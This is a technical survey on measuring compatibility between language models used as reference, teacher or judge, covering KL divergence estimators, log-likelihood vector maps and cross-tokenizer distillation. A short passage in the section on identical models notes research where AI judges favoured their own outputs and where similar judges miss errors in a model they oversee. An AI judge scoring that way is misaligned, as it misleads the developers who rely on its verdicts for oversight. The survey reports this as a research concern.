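# Measuring whether two language models are compatible before one serves as reference, teacher or judge for the other

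## Three jobs one language model can do for another

Developers of language models often use a second, already trained model to help train or test the first. The second model may serve as a fixed reference that the first has to stay near, as a teacher whose text or probabilities the first learns to reproduce, or as a judge that scores the first model's answers. The most capable model available often works badly in these jobs, though it is the obvious choice. Each attempt at training takes a full run, so researchers have looked for measurements that predict beforehand how well two models will work together.

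### Language models and tokens

A language model, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training (the stages that follow a model's first long pass over general text), assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Given the text so far, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. Sampling one token, appending it and repeating the step yields a complete response. The probability of a whole text is then a product, which the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives as

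$$P_\theta(u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n) = P_\theta(u_1) \times P_\theta(u_2 \mid u_1) \times \cdots \times P_\theta(u_n \mid u_1 \cdots u_{n-1}),$$

where u₁ to uₙ are the tokens in order, the bar means "given", and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, it gives the three together 0.09. Long responses have minute probabilities, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which add up instead of multiplying.

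A tokenizer is the fixed rule a model uses to cut text into tokens. One tokenizer might cut "unbelievable" into three pieces and another into two. Two models with different tokenizers make their predictions at different points in the same sentence, so their next-token probabilities cannot be matched one to one.

### Reference, teacher and judge

A **reference model** helps keep another model from changing too much during training. Training that rewards a model for some quality can push it too far. In *Regularization*, Lambert describes models that repeat themselves, switch languages or produce readable mathematics with wildly wrong answers. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) moves away from a fixed reference, which is normally a frozen copy of the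 policy from before this stage of training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does the same thing without a separate reward. Its data are prompts x, each with a better response y_w and a worse one y_l, and its loss for one such pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

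Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the better response, relative to the reference, by more than it raises that of the worse one. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters this way on about 64,000 response pairs, using a copy of the model from before this training as the reference. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, rose from 7.57 to 16.25 at the best setting of β.

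The reference is becoming less common in training tool-using agents. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists recent recipes that drop the penalty altogether, including those for GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. The reference remains standard in training on human preferences.

A **teacher** is a model that another model, the student, learns to imitate. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text the teacher has written. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the student Qwen3-8B-Base reached 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, after training on 400,000 prompts with responses from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. This method's weakness is that the student practises only in situations the teacher gets into, so an early mistake of its own can put it in a situation its training never covered.

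In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes a complete response (a rollout), and the teacher supplies a probability for each token in it. The training signal at each token is the teacher's log probability minus the student's, so a token is penalised when the teacher gives it a lower probability than the student did. In one of Thinking Machines' illustrations, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooks that they melt. The training signal penalises the tokens that start this line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which is entirely predictable from what the student has already written. Starting from the 60% student, on-policy distillation reached 70% in about 150 training steps.

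Off-policy distillation can work with only the teacher's text, but on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities and, in its usual token-by-token form, a tokenizer shared by teacher and student. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert gives this tokenizer requirement as part of the reason on-policy distillation thrives inside a single lab's model family.

A **judge** scores or compares the outputs of other models, often using a rubric, which is a checklist for one prompt. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and has softer criteria such as engaging language. *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of small models from Mistral, describes a training stage in which a judge checks each rollout against such a rubric, and the reward is the fraction of items the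 rollout satisfies. Judges are popular because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs one to ten dollars or more and a model's label costs less than a cent.

One project can involve all three jobs. Ministral 3 learned from a teacher during pretraining and from a judge during reinforcement learning. It was also trained with an online form of DPO, whose loss includes a reference model.

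### KL divergence and its two directions

The standard number for how far one model's probabilities lie from another's is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability P gives a text and the probability Q gives it, averaged over many texts sampled from P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it one, because exchanging P and Q can change the result.

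Suppose a teacher gives two continuations of a text a probability of 0.5 each, while the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The forward KL, KL(teacher‖student), averages over the teacher's text and is 1.61. The reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher), averages over the student's text and is 0.64. As the student's second probability shrinks towards zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL never passes 0.69. The forward KL therefore penalizes a student for missing anything the teacher might write, which pushes it to spread its probability widely. The reverse KL penalizes only what the student writes, so the student can settle on one of the teacher's ways of answering.

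| Job | Who writes the text | What the second model supplies | KL divergence involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | the policy, or a fixed set of response pairs in DPO | probabilities for that text | KL(policy‖reference) |
| Teacher, off-policy | the teacher | the text, sometimes with probabilities | KL(teacher‖student) |
| Teacher, on-policy | the student | probabilities for that text | KL(student‖teacher) |
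| Judge | the model under judgment | a score or a preference | none |

The off-policy row applies even when nobody computes a KL divergence. Ordinary training on the teacher's text minimises the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. The entropy does not depend on the student, so training can reduce only the KL.

The reference and the on-policy teacher are used in the same formula, with the trained model as the first argument. Thinking Machines could turn existing reinforcement learning code into on-policy distillation by changing only the line that sets which model the penalty compares against. The two roles differ in purpose, because a reference limits how far a reward moves the policy, whereas in distillation matching the teacher is the entire training objective.

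### Similarity and compatibility

Researchers can measure how similar two models are without training anything, by comparing their outputs or the internal activations that the same inputs produce. Compatibility is how well one model does a given job for another, and only the outcome defines it: the policy's score after training against that reference, the student's accuracy after learning from that teacher, or how often the judge's verdicts on that model are right. The same two models may therefore be a good pair for one job and a bad pair for another.

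The case of two identical models shows this. As a reference, an identical copy is the normal choice. As an on-policy teacher it is useless, because the log ratio is zero at every token and the student gets no training signal. As an off-policy teacher it can do harm. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own responses, and its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. They suggest that the model drifts because any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the distribution behind it, and the model learns those chance differences. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small LLaMA base model reached 4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after learning from its own text, and about 52% after learning from the best of fifteen other teachers.

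Self-distillation avoids this problem for teachers. A copy of the student receives a hint that the student does not, such as a note about a bug in its code, and the student learns to match the copy's probabilities. The two models have the same parameters, but the hint makes their distributions differ, and the student can learn from that difference.

A judge identical to the model it checks will also probably miss reasoning errors that come from the model's training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) states the general worry in its title. Lambert also points to research in which judges favoured their own outputs.

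Too little similarity is also a problem, at least for teachers. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) requires the teacher's most probable next tokens to overlap with the student's enough for the student to learn from them, but not so much that nothing is left to learn. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that the teacher needs "thinking patterns" compatible with the student's and capabilities that the student has not already acquired in training. If both papers are right, a measure of similarity alone cannot rank teachers from best to worst, because the best ones would have intermediate scores.

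### Choosing the second model

Without such a measure, most people would choose a model by its benchmark scores. When Panigrahi and colleagues used off-policy distillation to train a LLaMA model with a billion parameters, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its student's was only 0.11. The most accurate teacher, a LLaMA model seventy times the student's size, produced a student that scored 7.7 percentage points below the best one. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that the highest-scoring teacher was the least effective in on-policy distillation. In pretraining, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that weaker teachers could improve stronger students, and that making a teacher stronger could make the student worse.

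Whether a stronger model helps can depend on the training stage and on how the two models are related. Mistral's developers found that the smaller Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher in pretraining than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, but the same student models benefited from the stronger teacher in post-training. Liu and colleagues found that a stronger reference model helped only when it was related to the policy.

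The alternative is trial and error. The Qwen team's figures, which Thinking Machines quotes, put one on-policy distillation run at 1,800 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning took ten times as long and scored lower. Still, trying fifteen candidate teachers would take 27,000 GPU-hours. Panigrahi and colleagues considered fifteen teachers at eight sampling temperatures each (the temperature controls how random the teacher's text is), which makes 120 candidates for one student. Thinking Machines announced Qwen3-32B as its teacher but used Qwen3-8B instead, because the smaller model did slightly better.

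In 2024, Liu and colleagues suspected that a reference has to be similar enough to the policy. Their evidence for similarity was that the pairs that worked came from the same base model or the same model line. They called for analytical tools to measure similarity itself and named KL divergence as a candidate, but noted that the space of possible responses is so large that estimates from samples vary a great deal.

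### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of study help show whether any measurement can judge compatibility. One kind is mathematical proof, which shows what must follow from stated assumptions. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that their score GRACE, computed from the student's gradients on a teacher's text, gives an upper limit on how much one training update can depend on any single prompt. This is a reason to expect the score to work, but the proof covers only one update and real training takes many.

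Swap experiments keep the student and the training recipe fixed and change only the second model. Li and colleagues did this with two teachers of roughly equal benchmark performance, and one of the resulting students was clearly better. This shows that the choice of teacher made the difference, but it is weaker evidence of why, since any two finished models differ in many ways.

Studies of many pairs can test whether a measurement predicts how training will turn out. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap ratio for 17 pairs before training. This ratio is the share of the student's k most probable next tokens that are also among the teacher's k most probable. They then compared distilling on fresh rollouts throughout training with distilling on rollouts that the student generated once at the start. The lower the overlap, the more the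 second method tended to outperform the first, with a correlation of −0.73. The overlap ratio takes little compute to measure and predicts which method suits a pair, but it doesn't show whether the teacher was a good choice.

To find out which shared property matters, researchers have to pretrain models themselves and change one aspect of pretraining at a time. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* separately varied the teacher's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Such experiments come closest to isolating a cause, but their scale is limited because each condition requires pretraining another model.

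Auditing judges requires no training, so it is practical to cover many pairs of models. Researchers collect a judge's verdicts on answers whose quality is known from another source, and check whether the judge is more generous to models that resemble it. An audit can show that a judge is biased, but finding out how that bias affects a model trained on the judge's scores requires a training experiment.

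## Estimating the KL divergence between two models

KL divergence is a natural first candidate for measuring compatibility, but Liu and colleagues noted that estimates of it from samples vary a great deal. How much they vary depends on the estimator (the formula that turns sampled text into a number) and on how far apart the two models are.

### Sampling instead of summing

The definition of KL(P‖Q) contains a sum over every text that P could produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ different texts of exactly ten tokens, and responses have no fixed maximum length. Efficient exact methods exist for a few very simple kinds of model, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, see no reason to expect one for neural networks. Researchers therefore sample. The plain Monte Carlo estimator takes M texts from P and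 averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities:

$$\widehat{D}_{\text{MC}} = \frac{1}{M}\left[\log\frac{P(y^{(1)})}{Q(y^{(1)})} + \cdots + \log\frac{P(y^{(M)})}{Q(y^{(M)})}\right].$$

This estimator is unbiased, which means its average over many repetitions is the true KL. A single estimate can still be far off. The true KL is never negative, but an estimate can be, because P sometimes produces a text to which Q gives a higher probability than P does.

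One prediction step with only two possible tokens is enough to see the noise. Let P give the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and let Q give them 0.6 and 0.4. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.9 \log\tfrac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \log\tfrac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). In the other direction, KL(Q‖P) is 0.311. A token sampled from P gives a log ratio of 0.405 nine times out of ten and −1.386 the rest of the time. The standard deviation is 0.54, more than twice the quantity being estimated.

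### The always-positive estimator

Reinforcement learning code often uses a formula from a blog post. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, considers the ratio r = Q(y)/P(y). Its average over P's samples is exactly 1, because Q's probabilities add up to 1. Adding r − 1 to the log ratio therefore changes the individual estimates but not their average. The result goes by the name k3:

$$k_3 = (r - 1) - \log r.$$

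k3 is never negative because log r never exceeds r − 1. In the two-token example it is either 0.072 or 1.614. Its average is again 0.226, and its standard deviation is 0.46.

That is a small gain, but it grows as the two models get closer. Schulman compared pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for the plain estimator and 1.42 times for k3. When the true KL was 0.5, it was 2 times the true value for the plain estimator and 1.7 times for k3. Schulman had previously used another formula, k2, which is half the squared log ratio. It is about as noisy as k3 but is biased, by 0.2% in the first comparison and 25% in the second. According to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), DeepSeekMath used k3 for its reference penalty and Kimi k1.5 used k2.

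It matters a lot whether k3 is applied to single tokens or to whole responses. Suppose that every token of a response comes from the two distributions above, whatever came before it. The true KL then grows in proportion to the length, and the plain estimator's standard deviation grows with the square root of the length. The same is true of k3 if one computes it for each token and adds up the results. But the ratio r for a whole response is a product of token ratios. In this example the average of r² is 2 for one token and doubles with every further token, which has a drastic effect on k3:

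| Tokens | True KL | Standard deviation, plain | k3 per token, summed | k3 on the whole response | Exact sum at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 32 | 0 |
| 100 | 22.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 | about 10¹⁵ | 0 |

Amini and colleagues saw this problem in real models when they estimated the KL between GPT-2 trained with DPO to write positive film reviews and the original GPT-2. They used 512 prompts, with 4,000 responses to each. The plain estimator gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16 for a single sample, while whole-response k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 did worst on neutral and negative prompts, where the trained model occasionally wrote a negative review that the original model was far more likely to write. Scaling the correction term by a fitted coefficient instead of 1 removed the problem, but the result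 was then no better than the plain estimator.

The shortfall from 6.76 to 6.28 seems odd for an estimator that is unbiased in theory. Amini and colleagues attribute it to numerical instability, but missing rare samples could also be responsible. The ratio r averages 1 only because it is enormous for a few texts. In a batch without any of those texts, r is close to 0 almost everywhere, which makes k3 too low by nearly 1.

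### Exact sums within each step

The last column of the table belongs to the estimator that Amini and colleagues propose. At each position both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary anyway, so the KL of that one step is a finite sum and needs no sampling. Their estimator still samples whole responses from P, but it adds up these exact values along the way:

$$\widehat{D}_{\text{RB}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(P(\cdot \mid y^{(m)}_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, Q(\cdot \mid y^{(m)}_{<t})\Big),$$

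where y₍<t₎ is the prefix, the part of the response before position t. Statisticians call this kind of step Rao-Blackwellization: it replaces a random quantity by its average given part of the information. The result can't be negative, because every term is a KL.

The table shows no noise for this estimator only because the example's distributions do not depend on the prefix. In real text, the models agree after some prefixes and differ after others, so the estimate still varies with the prefixes sampled. Suppose the example had a second step. If the first step samples the first token, P and Q then agree completely. If it samples the second token, P always continues in the same way, and Q gives that continuation a probability of 1/6. The second step's KL is therefore either 0 or log 6 ≈ 1.79. The sum of exact steps is 0.226 nine times out of ten and 2.018 otherwise, which gives a standard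 deviation of 0.54.

The plain estimator has no noise in this case. P gives the two possible texts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and Q gives them 0.6 and 0.067, so the log ratio is 0.405 both times, which is the true KL. This contradicts a theorem in the 2025 paper that the new estimator's variance never exceeds the plain one's. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) corrected the claim with a different counterexample; Vieira and Cotterell co-wrote both papers. Averaging within a step reduces that step's variance, but deviations at different steps can cancel in the plain estimator, which lowers its total variance.

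Such cancellation doesn't seem to matter much in practice. In the film review experiment, the exact sums lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, which roughly halves the variance. When Re and colleagues repeated the experiment, they measured standard deviations of 3.32 for the plain estimator and 2.05 for the exact sums. Their figures are probably larger because the earlier ones describe an average over all 512 prompts. Dividing 3.32 by the square root of 512 gives 0.15, close to the earlier 0.16. A weighted mix of the two estimators, with the weight fitted to minimise variance, reached 1.90. With the ideal weight, such a mix never has a higher variance than the plain estimator. Re and colleagues also tested other pairs of models, and the exact sums reduced the variance in every configuration.

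Summing over the whole vocabulary requires access to both models' full distributions at every position, and enough memory to hold them. For a response of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, that means 150 million probabilities per model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reduces this by computing the sum exactly for only the k most probable tokens and sampling one token to represent the rest. The estimate is still unbiased and has less noise than sampling alone.

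It is less clear whether better estimates lead to better training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each estimator of the penalty. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and closeness to the reference, 76% were trained with the exact sums. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports no measurable gain from the full Rao-Blackwellized gradient. Training was most stable with a simpler version that ignores how each token affects later ones.

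The noise is manageable for a single measurement before training, at least when the models are closely related. Amini and colleagues got a typical error of about 2% with one response to each of 512 prompts, even using the plain estimator. Pairs that differ more could need many more samples, since a few rare texts may account for much of the KL.

### Scoring every model on the same texts

Sampling takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates, because each model has to generate text and every other model has to score it. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, avoid generating text. They took 10,000 passages of about 970 bytes each from the Pile, a large public corpus, and had each of 1,018 models compute the log probability of every passage. These 10,000 numbers form the model's log-likelihood vector. Computing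 the vector took about ten minutes on one GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters. Once they had all the vectors, they could compare any of the 517,653 pairs of models with simple arithmetic. The models don't need to share a tokenizer, because the vector contains only each passage's total log probability.

The vectors need centring before the comparison. From each model's scores one subtracts that model's average over all passages, and from each passage's scores one subtracts the average over all models. (The second subtraction moves the origin and leaves the distances as they were.) If q_i and q_j are the centred vectors of two models and N is the number of passages, then

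$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, p_j) \approx \frac{1}{2N}\,\lVert q_i - q_j \rVert^2.$$

It is surprising that this works, because a KL is an average over text from one of the two models and neither of them wrote these passages. A short derivation explains it. Write d(x) for log p_i(x) − log p_j(x), so that the KL is the average of d over text from p_i. Since p_j equals p_i times e^(−d), and the probabilities under p_j add up to 1, the average of e^(−d) over text from p_i must be 1. For small d, e^(−d) is about 1 − d + d²/2, which gives

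$$1 \approx 1 - \mathbb{E}[d] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[d^2], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[d] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[d^2].$$

The average of d is therefore as small as d². Its square is negligible, so E[d²] is nearly equal to the variance of d. If both models are also close to the distribution that the passages come from, the variance over the passages is nearly equal to the variance over text from p_i. The squared distance measures half the variance over the passages, so it is nearly equal to the average of k2, but it is computed on the passages rather than on text from p_i.

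The derivation also shows that the approximation is good when the models are close to each other and to the text, and gets worse with distance. For two-token distributions of (0.62, 0.38) and (0.6, 0.4), with text from the first, half the variance is 0.00083 and the true KL is 0.00084. For the earlier pair of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), half the variance is 0.144 on text from P and 0.385 on text from Q, but the true values are 0.226 and 0.311. Swapping the models doesn't change the result on a given text, so the approximation doesn't distinguish forward KL from reverse KL.

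This estimate is hard to check on real models because their exact KL divergence is hard to compute, which is also why the estimate is useful. For 287 models with a common tokenizer, the squared distances had a correlation of 0.904 with a reference value, but the researchers had only approximated that value from token-level scores on the same passages. In a separate check on Llama 2 and its chat version, they compared a token-level form of the distance with exact per-token KL, passage by passage, and found a correlation of 0.893.

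On the resulting map, models of the same family mostly lie together. The nearest neighbours of Llama 3 8B are re-uploads and fine-tuned versions of it. Unusual models have no close neighbours. CodeGemma 2B, which specialises in code, was more than ten times as far from its nearest neighbour as DeepSeek's 7B base model was from its own. The choice of text also matters, because models trained on the Pile gave the passages higher probabilities than their benchmark scores would suggest. Centring removes this advantage where it is uniform across passages.

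### A scale in bits per byte

A KL of 1,000 nats is hard to interpret by itself, because KL grows with the length of the text. Dividing by the average length in bytes and converting to bits gives a rate that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. This rate is the number of extra bits per byte needed to compress text from the first model using the second model's probabilities. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2026) uses log-likelihood vectors to find typical values. Many of its comparisons use Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints (copies saved during training).

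| Comparison | Median KL (bits per byte) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| Pythia 410M trained with different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| A model before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.48 | 0.61 |
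| A model before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 | 5.3 |

A random seed sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. For comparison, Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of the passages at about 0.71 bits per byte.

A fine-tuned model is usually close to its base model, but some are far enough away to raise the mean KL to 1.5, so a shared base doesn't guarantee similar outputs. Size matters even when the training data are the same. The KL between the Pythia models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters was 1.7, higher than for a typical pair of the same type. A large teacher may therefore differ from a small student more than you would expect from models in the same family.

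The measure can also reveal training faults. Two of the nine extra Pythia seeds were much further from the other models than those models were from one another, and both had sudden jumps in their training loss. The table excludes these two. Differences in weights would be much harder to interpret. Late in training, the squared distance between a Pythia model's weights and their earlier values grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the distance between log-likelihood vectors grew far more slowly. The weights therefore kept drifting with little effect on the model's predictions.

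Comparisons between rows need care because the rows come from different models. The quantization figures cover 50 popular models of many kinds, whereas the seed figures cover small Pythia models whose training data closely resemble the passages. Kishino and colleagues also removed 300 irregular passages from the Pythia comparisons. These differences may explain why 8-bit quantization, implausibly, seems to change a model more than training it again from scratch with another seed does.

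The largest values are also doubtful because the derivation assumed small differences. If a token covers about four bytes, 2.2 bits per byte is almost nine bits per token, or a typical probability ratio of several hundred. These values are therefore better for ranking pairs of models than for estimating the KL.

### Prompts and responses

References, teachers and judges all work with responses to prompts, so passages from a corpus represent these jobs poorly. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) adapts the method by replacing each passage with a fixed pair of prompt and response. A model's score is the log probability of the response given the prompt. The squared distance between two models then approximates the KL divergence between their response distributions, averaged over the prompts the researcher chose.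 The paper maps 552 models using prompts and responses from Tulu 3, a public dataset for instruction training.

A more direct check used eight instruction-tuned models and 10,000 prompts. Each model wrote its own response to every prompt, and the researchers computed the plain Monte Carlo estimate for each pair. They averaged the two directions because the vector distance is the same in both. The rank correlation between these averages and the vector distances was 0.94. In a second test with 24 models and 1,000 prompts, it was 0.83. That is high enough to shortlist promising candidates, but choosing between two close ones would still require samples from the models themselves.

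### What a KL value leaves out

The KL divergence between two language models depends on the prompts used to measure it. When Oyama and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their prompts, or repeated each prompt, the models' positions on the map shifted systematically. Two models can be close on everyday questions and far apart on mathematics, and an average over both would hide this. Resampling within one corpus is a much weaker test of this dependence. Kishino and colleagues drew a new set of 10,000 passages from the Pile and found a correlation of 0.99 between the old and new distances, but they did not try other kinds of text.

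The estimate also depends on which source produced the text. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the reference page for a function that computes k3 token by token, explains that the estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the first model. On other text the function still returns a positive number, but that number estimates neither KL(P‖Q) nor KL(Q‖P). Suppose the tokens in the first example came from a third source that produces both equally often. The plain log ratio would average −0.49 and k3 would average 0.84, while the true divergences are 0.226 and 0.311. It is easy to make this mistake with a dataset of stored responses, such as the pairs used in DPO. A student's loss on a teacher's text, a common substitute for forward KL, does use text from the right model, but it includes the teacher's entropy.

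Finally, a KL doesn't show which model is better. In the example, training that moves a policy from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1) improves it if the first token is the right answer and makes it worse if the second is, but the KL from its reference is 0.226 in both cases. Centring log-likelihood vectors even discards the average score, which would at least show which model fits the passages better.

A model's position on the map carries some information about its abilities. A regression on the centred vectors of 996 models predicted their average score on six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.976. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* notes that near-copies of the same model may have been in both the training and test data, which would make prediction easier. Even perfect predictions of benchmark scores would be of limited use for choosing a teacher, because Panigrahi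 and colleagues found that a teacher's accuracy is a poor predictor of its student's accuracy.

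## Comparing models that cut text into different tokens

Computing the KL exactly at each step requires both models to choose from the same list of tokens, and models from different families rarely do. In *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues (2024) found that BLOOMZ's tokenizer contains only 30% of Mistral's vocabulary.

### Where the comparison breaks down

*SimCT* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates two problems. First, the vocabularies differ, so the two next-token distributions cover different outcomes. The KL divergence contains the ratio P(x)/Q(x) for every outcome x, and this ratio has no meaning when the second model has no token x. Second, the models cut the same text in different places.

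Suppose one model splits "unhappy" into un + happy, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and another splits it into unh + appy, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9. None of the four tokens has a counterpart in the other model's split. Multiplying each model's token probabilities gives a probability for the whole word, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the first and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the second. The log ratio on this shared span is log(0.20/0.27) = −0.30.

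Multiplying token probabilities in the same way gives the probability of a whole response. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over texts is therefore defined even when their tokenizers differ, and the plain Monte Carlo estimator can measure it because it uses only total log probabilities. (Model maps in bits per byte rely on the same fact.) But two such models can't be compared at each token, which matters most for on-policy distillation and for reference penalties that work token by token. DPO uses the probabilities of whole responses, so its reference can have a different tokenizer, and at least one such reference has helped. A judge's tokenizer makes no difference because the judge reads text.

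A text's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. If the first model also gives 0.01 to u + nhappy, its probability for the string is 0.21 and the log ratio is −0.25. Researchers usually score only the sequence that the tokenizer produces, since models rarely generate the others.

A model can give misleading next-token probabilities when a span of text ends partway through one of its tokens. Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, give the example of Llama 3 and the prompt "111+11=12". The correct answer is 122, but the model will never write "2" next, because its tokenizer has a single token for "122" and the model has never seen the token "12" followed by "2". A student that reads single bytes would learn from this teacher that the correct digit is wrong. Researchers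 call this effect tokenization bias.

### Checking for a shared tokenizer

Even models from one family can have different tokenizers. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-2B mostly cut text in the same places, but not always. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation as Probability Transport*, compared four things before they trained any pair:

- the numbered list of tokens, in order
- any later additions to that list
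- the ID numbers of special tokens, such as the one that ends a text
- the chat template, which turns a conversation into a single string with markers for each speaker's turn

They then tokenized a fixed set of conversations for both models, required identical IDs throughout, and excluded every pair of models that failed any check. Skipping these checks is risky because a mismatch can go unnoticed. If ID 500 means "the" in one model and "cat" in the other, the KL formula still returns a plausible number.

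A few special tokens can have a large effect on a model's performance after it switches tokenizers. Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti (2025), in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, moved a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to Qwen2's tokenizer. The model averaged 55.1 on seven benchmarks when it kept its own special tokens, but 46.4 with Qwen2's. Qwen2 has no token for the beginning of a text, and models that have one often place much of their attention on it. A Llama 3.2 model lost only one point in the same test.

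### Matching probabilities by rank

The crudest way around a tokenizer mismatch ignores which tokens correspond. Boizard and colleagues' method, Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest at every position and adds up the differences:

$$\sum_i \left|\, p_{(i)} - q_{(i)} \,\right|,$$

where p₍ᵢ₎ and q₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th largest probabilities of the student and the teacher. The idea comes from optimal transport, which measures the cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between outcomes. That normally requires a cost for each pair of tokens. Boizard and colleagues had no information about which tokens were related, so they gave every pair the same cost, and their formula keeps only the sorted values.

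Suppose a teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, while the student gives "no" 0.7 and "yes" 0.3. Both sorted lists are 0.7 and 0.3, so the rank-matching distance is zero, although the KL divergence is 0.34. Rank matching can therefore teach a student how confident to be, but not which tokens to favor. In ULD, the student learns that from the other part of the loss, which is ordinary training on the teacher's text.

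ULD also compares one model's fifth position with the other's fifth position, even if the two tokenizers have reached different places in the text. *Multi-Level Optimal Transport for Universal Cross-Tokenizer Knowledge Distillation on Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses one ranking for a whole sequence instead of a new one at each position. The matching is more consistent but still relies on ranks.

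### Using the tokens that both models have

Different vocabularies usually have many tokens in common. *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (Hugging Face, 2025) introduced GOLD (General On-Policy Logit Distillation), which compares the probabilities of these shared tokens directly and uses rank matching for the rest. GOLD first has to line up the two token sequences. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) describes one way to do this, using synchronization points where both sequences have spelled out the same text so far. In "unhappy", one model has a token boundary after "un" and the other after "unh", so the next synchronization point is at the end of the word.

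*Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler approach that uses only positions where one student token covers the same text as one teacher token. At these positions, the method drops the tokens that the models don't share, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and computes the reverse KL. In the three model pairs tested, the shared tokens made up only 39% to 65% of the combined vocabularies, but 86% to 97% of the tokens in the students' responses matched one to one and could be used. At the matched positions, the shared tokens held about 99% or more of each model's probability. Most entries in a large vocabulary are rare, so they contribute little to a typical response.

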